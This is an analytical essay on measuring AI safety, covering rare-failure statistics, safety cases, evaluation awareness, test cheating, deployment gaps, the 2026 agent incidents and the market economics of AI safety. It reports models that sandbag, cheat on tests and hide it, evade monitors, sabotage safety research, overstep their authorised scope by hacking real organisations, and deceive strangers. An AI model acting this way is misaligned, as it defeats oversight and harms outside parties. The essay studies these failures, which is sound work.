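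A more optimistic forecast needs some other reason for confidence, such as the developer's record, but records are short. If a developer's last five products all met their target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 6 in 7 chance of meeting its target. This estimate assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

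Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a chatbot can hold thousands of test conversations at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They argued that the doubt was now about the test equipment and whatever decides if an answer is correct. For AI, the judge is usually another model. In the comparison of vendors A and B, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 1,000 would add about 235 false failures to each vendor's total, far more than the 24 and 47 real ones. People would have to check every flagged answer, and they still wouldn't see the failures the judge had missed.

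According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Recording only whether a model passes or fails discards information. Two questions may both get refusals in a test, although one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures that a test was too small to show.

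They first estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each test question, either by asking it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. They then took the ten riskiest questions and measured how quickly the highest risk grew with the number of questions. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions this growth follows a regular curve:

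−ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n

where p is the risk of the riskiest question among n.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this curve it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had seen only refusals could predict that somebody would soon get a harmful answer.

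Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 questions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a product it should have held back.

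Most of these forecasts targeted one exact sentence, such as a statement that mixing two household products makes chlorine gas, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment allowed for this by searching answers for a keyword. In that experiment, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

The forecasts also assume that real questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The method may be useful when an existing pattern of use grows, since a developer can sample recent conversations, but it is less convincing for a new kind of attack. The experiments also didn't go beyond a few hundred thousand questions, while the leading chatbots receive billions. Extrapolating that far carries the same risk as in Butler and Finelli's example, because the forecast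 depends on a trend continuing well past the data.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed for the first step. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the change. For example, if the altered version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling of the same size would usually find no failures. They also predicted the worst risk among unseen questions with good accuracy, but this test was fairly easy because they had split their rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both the data used to make the predictions and the data used to check them.

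Most buyers could not use this technique, because it requires access to the files that contain the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only the model's answers. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. But their program assembled the prompts from word fragments by a mathematical rule, and they state that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use. They also note that an OpenAI method that simulates realistic use becomes imprecise when failures are rare. So far, the methods that can measure the rarest failures tend to use the least realistic questions.

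### Safety cases

If tests can't show that a failure is rare enough, a developer has to offer other reasons to believe that it is. The developer can set these out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and others adopted them later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024.

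A safety case is a broad claim divided into narrower ones, with an explanation of how the evidence supports each. For example, a bank might claim that its customer-service chatbot cannot move customers' money. Showing that the chatbot has no connection to the payment system would be enough to prove this, but no number of test conversations without a failure would be. The ability to use such evidence is the main advantage of a safety case over testing alone. Safety cases work best for systems with narrow uses and limited access.

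The argument for a general-purpose chatbot is more complicated. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1 harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses 1 harmful answer in 100. If the two fail independently, only 1 harmful request in 100,000 gets a harmful answer past the filter, and the developer can establish both rates with tests of a manageable size. But the requests that cause the model to fail may also be the ones that cause the filter to fail. If the filter misses half of the model's harmful answers, the rate is 1 in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini described this effect in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

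They also calculated that combining a developer's good record with a long test that found no failures justifies only modestly more confidence than either alone. A safety case can show the reasoning so that a critic can attack the weakest step, but it can't strengthen weak evidence.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object to how AI researchers write them. In aerospace, the case begins with the design and continues until the product goes out of service. A manufacturer argues that a plane is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. AI researchers mostly start the case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack rests on test results, with no argument to connect them. Engineers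 call the worst outcome "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, has warned that safety cases can harm developers' reasoning, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence.

Test results may also be untrustworthy. In 2024 Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a future model that might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer who can't rule that out can't treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. The safety case must rest on something else, such as restrictions that would hold even if the model tried to get around them.

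Some developers have begun to make the kinds of decisions that a full safety case would record. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could accept a less demanding target early in a system's life, if everyone recognised this as a political decision about acceptable risk. A limited release at least keeps the number of conversations small while developers gather evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release inside the company, where staff using a new model found kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed.

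## Do test results hold once a system is in use?

A test shows how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A larger sample doesn't correct for a difference between the two. Even 300 million test conversations without a failure would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use if it could tell that it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

### Evaluation awareness

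Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because the model may act differently outside tests, as drivers who slow down for speed cameras may speed elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the model may have learned during training that certain situations call for extra care.

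Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share s of the test runs, and misbehaves at a rate r in the others, testers will see

observed rate = (1 − s) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and testers see misbehaviour in 1 run in 1,000. If the model suspected a test in half the runs, its rate of misbehaviour in the other half was 1 in 500, which is not a big change. But if it suspected a test in 99% of the runs, the rate in the remaining 1% was 1 in 10. If it always suspects a test, testers learn nothing about how often it would misbehave when it doesn't, however many runs they do.

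Testers can't observe s directly, but they can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer) and count how often it mentions the possibility of a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

The system cards of 2026 contain newer figures from three kinds of test. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo put Astra, the company's leading model, through six scenarios that gave it chances to deceive people or sabotage work. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra produce that step, while another AI model imitated the tools. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK's AI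 Security Institute (AISI) had the model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether it would undermine safety research. In a second version, the model took over a task in which the sabotage had already begun.

| Model | Test | Samples that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, lower effort | 41.1% |
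| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, same lower effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI's research task | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI's task with sabotage under way | 2.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies by these figures. But Astra mentioned testing more often than the older OpenAI model in both comparisons. In the original Codex sessions, where several models did real work, the share mentioning testing was 0.76%.

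Talk of testing has not risen steadily across Anthropic's models. Anthropic found significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but less in Opus 5, and could not explain the drop. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two measures moved in opposite directions for that model.

A model that rarely says it suspects a test may still suspect one. AISI kept down the rate at which Opus 5 voiced suspicion by making the scenarios more realistic. But when AISI asked it to tell real usage data from an imitation of the same data, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good test results represented behaviour in use.

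Anthropic found more direct signs of unstated suspicion using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. In one task, Opus 5 had to audit expenses, and its instructions didn't mention grading. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include two overlapping charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced "the grader likely won't care", and the final report counted the receipt twice without a note. The translation could be wrong, and the data came from an early version of the model. If the translation is right, counting the suspicions a model states in its chain of thought will miss some cases.

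There is less evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing that model's awareness of testing modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test. So the improvement doesn't depend on the tasks where Astra voiced suspicion, although it could still depend on suspicion that Astra didn't voice. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way, given Astra's high awareness of testing and a testing period of three days.

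### How should testers score a cheat?

A test result also depends on what the testers do when a model breaks the rules. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

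METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate changed enormously depending on how those attempts were treated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
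| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the attempts with cheating are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the model's horizon would be shorter than a day under the first rule, longer than a day under the second, and exactly a day under the third.

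Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheats as failures can underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding loopholes, which is a skill but not the one being measured. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

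The choice doesn't always matter this much. Anthropic found three more answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended means on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

A time horizon measures capability, not safety. The cheating is more relevant to safety, but the usual rule counts it as failure, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know about it. METR reported the cheating separately, along with signs that Sol concealed misbehaviour.

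METR found it reassuring that this conduct was so easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The terms of the evaluation required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

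Astra, released less than three months later, misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests. But it was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI attributes the better results to better training, and can point to several tests that it built after training was complete. A model that had only become better at recognising tests might produce similar results. The fall in misbehaviour is welcome either way, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if Astra's reasoning were easier to monitor.

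### The system tested and the system sold

Even if a model doesn't change its behaviour because it is being tested, it could behave differently for customers, who rarely get exactly the system the testers used. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the product's filters to check the model's own behaviour. Those results may understate how well the product protects people.

Instructions can matter as much as filters. OpenAI placed four models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and counted unwanted outcomes, such as payments the user had not authorised. It then repeated the test with the instructions users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates of unwanted outcomes are higher than in ordinary work.

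| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instructions more than halved the rate for all three GPT-5.6 models but made little difference to Astra. For unauthorised transactions alone, Sol's rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Sol did slightly better than Luna without the instructions and slightly worse with them, although gaps that small may be noise. A firm that builds its own agent on one of these models may write different instructions, in which case neither column would show the rate for its product.

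Some safeguards change which model responds. When a filter detects a risky request to Claude Opus 5, it may pass the request to the older Opus 4.8 or end the conversation. Anthropic found that this arrangement scored worse on several measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is more willing to go along with misuse. Anthropic still considers the arrangement safer because the older model is less able to help an attacker. That argument is reasonable, but under this arrangement a customer who compares scores for Opus 5 will sometimes be talking to a different model.

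Whether test results hold also depends on how a customer reaches the model. Safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over a direct connection without them. A household using the site and a firm using the direct connection therefore get different levels of protection from the same model. OpenAI warns that some of Astra's published cyber-security results come from a special-access version, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the default product.

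Products also change after release. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Someone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol because of its original results may now be using an updated version under the same name. A company can also correct its published results. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a list of corrections within two days, including a revised description of some safeguards. Publishing corrections is good practice, but a buyer who read the first version would have to check again to see them.

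### Did tests predict the incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests. Although none of these cases involved an ordinary customer, they are useful for checking whether test results predict how a system behaves in use, because the agents had more freedom than in most earlier tests and their actions had real consequences.

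Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

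The third case, from AISI's *Incident Report*, has the clearest numbers. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer software project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

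Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left behind.

There had been warnings about both models. METR had reported Sol's cheating and concealment about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. AISI had tested whether Claude models would continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage had begun. Mythos 5 did so in 13.6% of samples, while four other Claude models ranged from 0.1% to 1.7%. Anthropic published that result on 24 July, the day before the unsanctioned actions began. The test had correctly identified Mythos 5 as the Claude model most likely to cause trouble, but it covered sabotage inside a laboratory, and nobody could have predicted from it that an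 agent would try to deceive strangers on the internet. AISI says the behaviour went further than it had expected.

Anthropic had found much better results when it monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5. Fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model) included attempts to get around restrictions or to use a service illegitimately, which Anthropic called comparable to the rate for Mythos 5. The two findings are consistent, because one run of a hacking challenge contains many completions, and office work seldom involves a nearly impossible task. The very low average was the more reassuring number to publish, but such an average can hide a high rate in one unusual setting.

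The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI accepts part of this criticism. Its choices helped to make the behaviour possible, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. A sound judgement about the risk from one model can be out of date for the next. AISI had considered this kind of access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

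OpenAI and AISI introduced better tests after the incidents. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target near extremely hard hacking tasks, similar to those behind the Hugging Face break-in. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. AISI built a simulation, based on similar incidents, in which Astra could attack outside software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions left it unclear whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra therefore overstepped its limits in 0% of runs on OpenAI's test and 12% on AISI's, and slightly different instructions cut the latter rate to 0.4%.

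Evaluation awareness also makes the 12% hard to interpret. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes found real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, the test overstates the danger it poses. AISI warns against relying on that explanation, because in previous incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. A model that makes this mistake could be more dangerous than one that never considers whether it is being tested.

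Tests did affect at least one release. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. To inform a decision like this, a test only has to reveal a failure that the developer is unwilling to accept, not predict how often it will occur in use. However, the decision followed a summer of break-ins, and we cannot know whether OpenAI would have acted on the same results in the spring.

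### Counting harm after release

An alternative to predicting harm is to count it, and developers are in the best position to do this because they hold the records of use. OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks is close to such a count. Its monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

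These figures are more useful than most because the number of tasks behind them is known. But they describe software work by OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI advises against treating them as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The monitor also relied partly on the models' chains of thought, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Customers also have to rely on the developer's own account for all of this.

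Other industries have adverse-event reporting systems, which are official channels through which companies, professionals or the public report harm, and sometimes near misses, involving a product. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the American system for medicines to a disaster in the 1930s, when more than 100 people died after taking a drug that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. Such reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, which are the harms most AI benchmarks are worst at detecting.

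Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems used in the United States, covering medicines, vaccines, aviation, vehicles, data security and AI. The only one specific to AI was the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by non-governmental organisations. Reporting to it is voluntary, and people who report have no formal legal protection. By contrast, drug manufacturers must report, and pilots who report a safety problem to a scheme run by NASA and the aviation regulator get some immunity from penalties.

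A list of incidents can prove that something has happened, but not how often. For that, one also needs the number of uses (the denominator) and the share of incidents that people report:

true rate = reports / (share reported × number of uses)

Suppose chatbot A has 120 reports of dangerous medical advice from 600 million conversations, and chatbot B has 30 from 30 million. A has four times as many reports, but B has five times as many per million conversations (1 compared with 0.2). Suppose also that A's users report 1 incident in 50, while B has a prominent complaints button and its users report 1 in 10. The true rate is then 10 incidents per million conversations for both. A buyer who knew only the number of reports would choose B, and one who also knew the number of conversations would choose A, even though both chatbots give dangerous medical advice equally often.

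Gailmard and colleagues say that interpreting reports requires usage statistics, including how often a model is used and how common particular kinds of request are. Outsiders rarely have either figure for a commercial chatbot. The right denominator for a rate of harm also depends on the kind of harm. For bad advice about suicide, it would be the number of conversations about suicide.

Under-reporting is probably worse for AI than for medicines. Gailmard and colleagues found that voluntary schemes in other industries tend to miss incidents even when they protect the people who report. And people can only report harms they notice. A patient with a rash may suspect a new pill, but a user whose chatbot flattered him into a bad investment may blame the market, and the victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Even developers with full records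 can be slow to notice problems. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July, for example, covered evaluations going back to April.

Gailmard and colleagues propose making incident reporting compulsory for the main developers and voluntary for everyone else. The compulsory reports would at first cover only a narrow list of severe events, because a vague duty could bring regulators too many trivial reports. The researchers also suggest not punishing companies that report promptly and honestly, unless the companies were wilfully negligent. Without some protection like this, a company has reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. If buyers judge products by the number of known incidents, a developer that monitors its models carefully and makes it easy to complain will appear more dangerous than a rival that does neither.

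## Why can a buyer not tell a safe system from an unsafe one?

A buyer who can't rely on published test scores or incident counts can still try the product, which is how people judge most of what they buy. Whether buyers can judge safety this way depends on what they can observe and when.

### What a buyer can see, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay for it, but they have to use an experience good to judge it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes and wine as examples. A shopper can try on a coat before buying it but has to open a bottle of wine to taste it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Repairs are the typical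 case. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one.

An AI assistant has qualities of all three kinds.

| When the buyer finds out | Examples |
|---|---|
| Before paying (search) | Price, speed, layout, refusal of a harmless request during a free trial |
| In use (experience) | Code that doesn't run, insulting answers, an agent that deletes a file the user needed |
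| Perhaps never (credence) | Bad medical advice that sounds right, an invented legal citation, a security hole in code that works |

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI as a Credence Good*. Users can usually see a system's price and rough speed, but often can't verify an answer even after acting on it. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people saw an algorithm's advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

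Some buyers can spot a flaw that others miss. A programmer may notice a security hole, and a doctor may notice bad medical advice. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Presumably the doctors could tell which operations were unnecessary.

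An AI company has less of an advantage over its buyers than a mechanic has over his customers, but its buyers are no better informed. A mechanic examines each car and knows what it needs, so he can cheat each customer individually, whereas an AI company sells much the same model to everyone and may not know how often it fails.

### How unsafe products can drive out safe ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" and the buyer doesn't. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. Economists call this adverse selection.

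Suppose a safe AI assistant is worth $30 a month to a buyer and costs $18 to provide, while an unsafe one is worth $10 and costs $5. If buyers can't tell them apart but know that a share q of them are safe, the most they will pay is

price = 30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

Safe sellers cover their costs only if this is at least $18, which requires q to be at least 0.4.

| Share of assistants that are safe | Price | Safe seller's profit per customer | Unsafe seller's profit per customer |
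|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $26 | $8 | $21 |
| 50% | $20 | $2 | $15 |
| 40% | $18 | $0 | $13 |
| 30% | $16 | −$2 | $11 |
| 0% | $10 | None left | $5 |

Below 40%, safe sellers lose money and leave, and the price falls to $10. Buyers then pay $10 for something worth $10, so they may not feel cheated. The loss comes from the safe assistants that are no longer sold, each of which would have created $12 of value above its cost every month, compared with only $5 for an unsafe one.

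Safe sellers are also under pressure to drop their safeguards when they make up more than 40% of the market, because an unsafe seller earns $13 more per customer at any price. In a market of 100 equal-sized sellers, half of them safe, a safe seller that drops its safeguards saves $13 per customer, while the price falls by only 20 cents for everyone. Akerlof made the same point about markets in general: when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A market that starts with plenty of safe products can therefore end up with none.

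In his own formal example, the outcome is even worse, because no cars are sold at all. With his amounts scaled up, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car still on offer is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay for it.

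The market for AI has not disappeared, and it wouldn't in the example of the two assistants either, because even the unsafe one is worth more than it costs. The example assumes that buyers know the share of safe products, which is more doubtful. If they believed it was 90% when it was 30%, they would pay $28 for assistants worth $16 on average. Safe sellers would stay in business, but they would still earn $13 less per customer than unsafe ones.

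### How slowly experience teaches

The owner of a car finds out what it is like by driving it. Users of a chatbot learn about rare failures much more slowly. Take vendors A and B again, whose chatbots fail in 1 and 2 conversations in 10,000. Someone who has three conversations a day will have about 1,000 in eleven months. The chance of at least one failure in that time is

vendor A: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

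vendor B: 1 − 0.9998^1,000 ≈ 18%

About 90% of A's users and 82% of B's will therefore have no failures to report, and may recommend the product to their friends.

A clean record is weak evidence that the user has the safer chatbot. If he started with no idea which of the two he had, 1,000 conversations without a failure should raise his confidence that he has the safer one from 50% to about 52%. To reach 95%, he would need about 29,000 clean conversations, which would take 27 years. A failure is stronger evidence, but one or more failures in the first 1,000 conversations would still leave about a one-in-three chance that he has the safer chatbot.

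These figures assume that users recognise every failure. If they recognise one in ten, as they might with bad medical advice, the chance of noticing any failure in 1,000 conversations falls to about 1% for A and 2% for B.

Differences in ability are far easier to detect than differences in safety. If one assistant fails at 20% of office tasks and another at 30%, a firm could tell them apart with about 290 tasks each, by the same standard that required 235,000 conversations with each vendor. A small office could run that many tasks in a week or two. AI companies therefore hear quickly from customers when a rival's product is more capable, but hardly ever when it is slightly less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition in AI can reward qualities buyers can see before they pay over those that matter afterwards.

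Users could learn much more by pooling their experience. A million people with 1,000 conversations each would together see about 100,000 failures from A or 200,000 from B. But outsiders seldom have the reports and usage figures needed to estimate these rates.

### Blaming the vendor or the technology

A customer who notices a failure has to decide what to conclude about the vendor. This is fairly simple when the failure is one of capability. If a chatbot can't fix a spreadsheet, a rival can win the sale by fixing it in front of the customer. But if the chatbot leaks a confidential file, the rival can't easily demonstrate that its own product wouldn't, because leaks are rare enough that even an unsafe product would usually get through a demonstration without one. The customer might change vendors, or he might decide that AI in general isn't ready for confidential work.

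In the second case, rivals suffer for a failure they didn't cause. A company that prevents a failure therefore shares the benefit with its rivals, so it has reason to spend less on safety than would be best for the industry and its customers. It also has a reason to share its safety research, since a competitor's disaster would hurt its own sales. Companies may have other reasons to share research or withhold it.

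Some safety differences are easy to demonstrate. Anyone can type the same harmless request into two chatbots and see which one refuses. Buyers can also learn which company was behind a very public failure, as they could when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic's models had breached organisations too, so a worried customer had no obvious vendor to switch to.

Blame is harder to assign when a firm builds its product on somebody else's model. If a travel company's AI booking agent makes a payment the customer didn't authorise, the fault could lie in the model, the company's instructions or the payment software. The customer will probably blame the travel company, which may not know the cause either.

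### Why don't safe sellers simply prove it?

A company with a safer product has a reason to publish evidence of its safety. Its competitors should then have to do the same, according to a classic argument that Zhang and colleagues trace to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose five sellers offer assistants worth $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30, and each seller can prove its assistant's quality at no cost. If they all stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $20. The sellers of the $25 and $30 assistants can get more by publishing their evidence. The average of the other three is then $15, so the seller of the $20 assistant publishes too. That leaves an average of $12.50, so the seller of the $15 assistant also publishes. Only the last seller has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer from its silence that its assistant is worth $10. Economists call this process unravelling.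 If it worked for AI safety, no law would be needed to make companies disclose their evidence.

The argument holds only if sellers can prove safety cheaply and convincingly. For rare failures, such proof mostly doesn't exist. A seller's silence is then weaker evidence that its system is unsafe, because a seller with a safe system might also be silent for lack of a good test.

Sellers can also choose which evidence to publish. If two equally safe chatbots take twenty tests, with small differences due to luck, each will probably come out ahead on about ten, and each company can truthfully advertise the ten it won. More than 200 safety benchmarks exist, so a buyer can't infer from a missing score that the system did badly on that test.

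Buyers must also notice when a seller leaves out information and infer that it is probably unfavourable. Research on food labels suggests that many don't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which makers of healthier food volunteered nutritional information and makers of less healthy food often didn't. When labelling became compulsory, demand shifted. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, they would have learned little from the labels.

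Zhang and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the proof is genuine but only some users understand it. Two companies each choose between a reliable AI model and a less reliable one. The reliable one is slower and costs more to run, and the company that offers it can pay for proof of its quality, such as a certificate. Users who don't understand the proof give the product no credit for reliability, although they benefit from it if they use it. Averaged over all users,

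perceived advantage = (share who understand × value of reliability) − cost of slower service

In the earlier example, safety was worth $20 a month and cost $13 to provide. Suppose the safe assistant is also slower, and that users would pay $3 to avoid the wait. The safe assistant is then more profitable only if its perceived advantage exceeds $13, which requires more than 80% of users to understand the proof. If 70% do, the perceived advantage is $11 (70% of $20, minus $3), and neither company will offer it, even though everyone who used it would gain $17 of real benefit for $13 of extra cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Paying for development and the proof would raise the threshold further.

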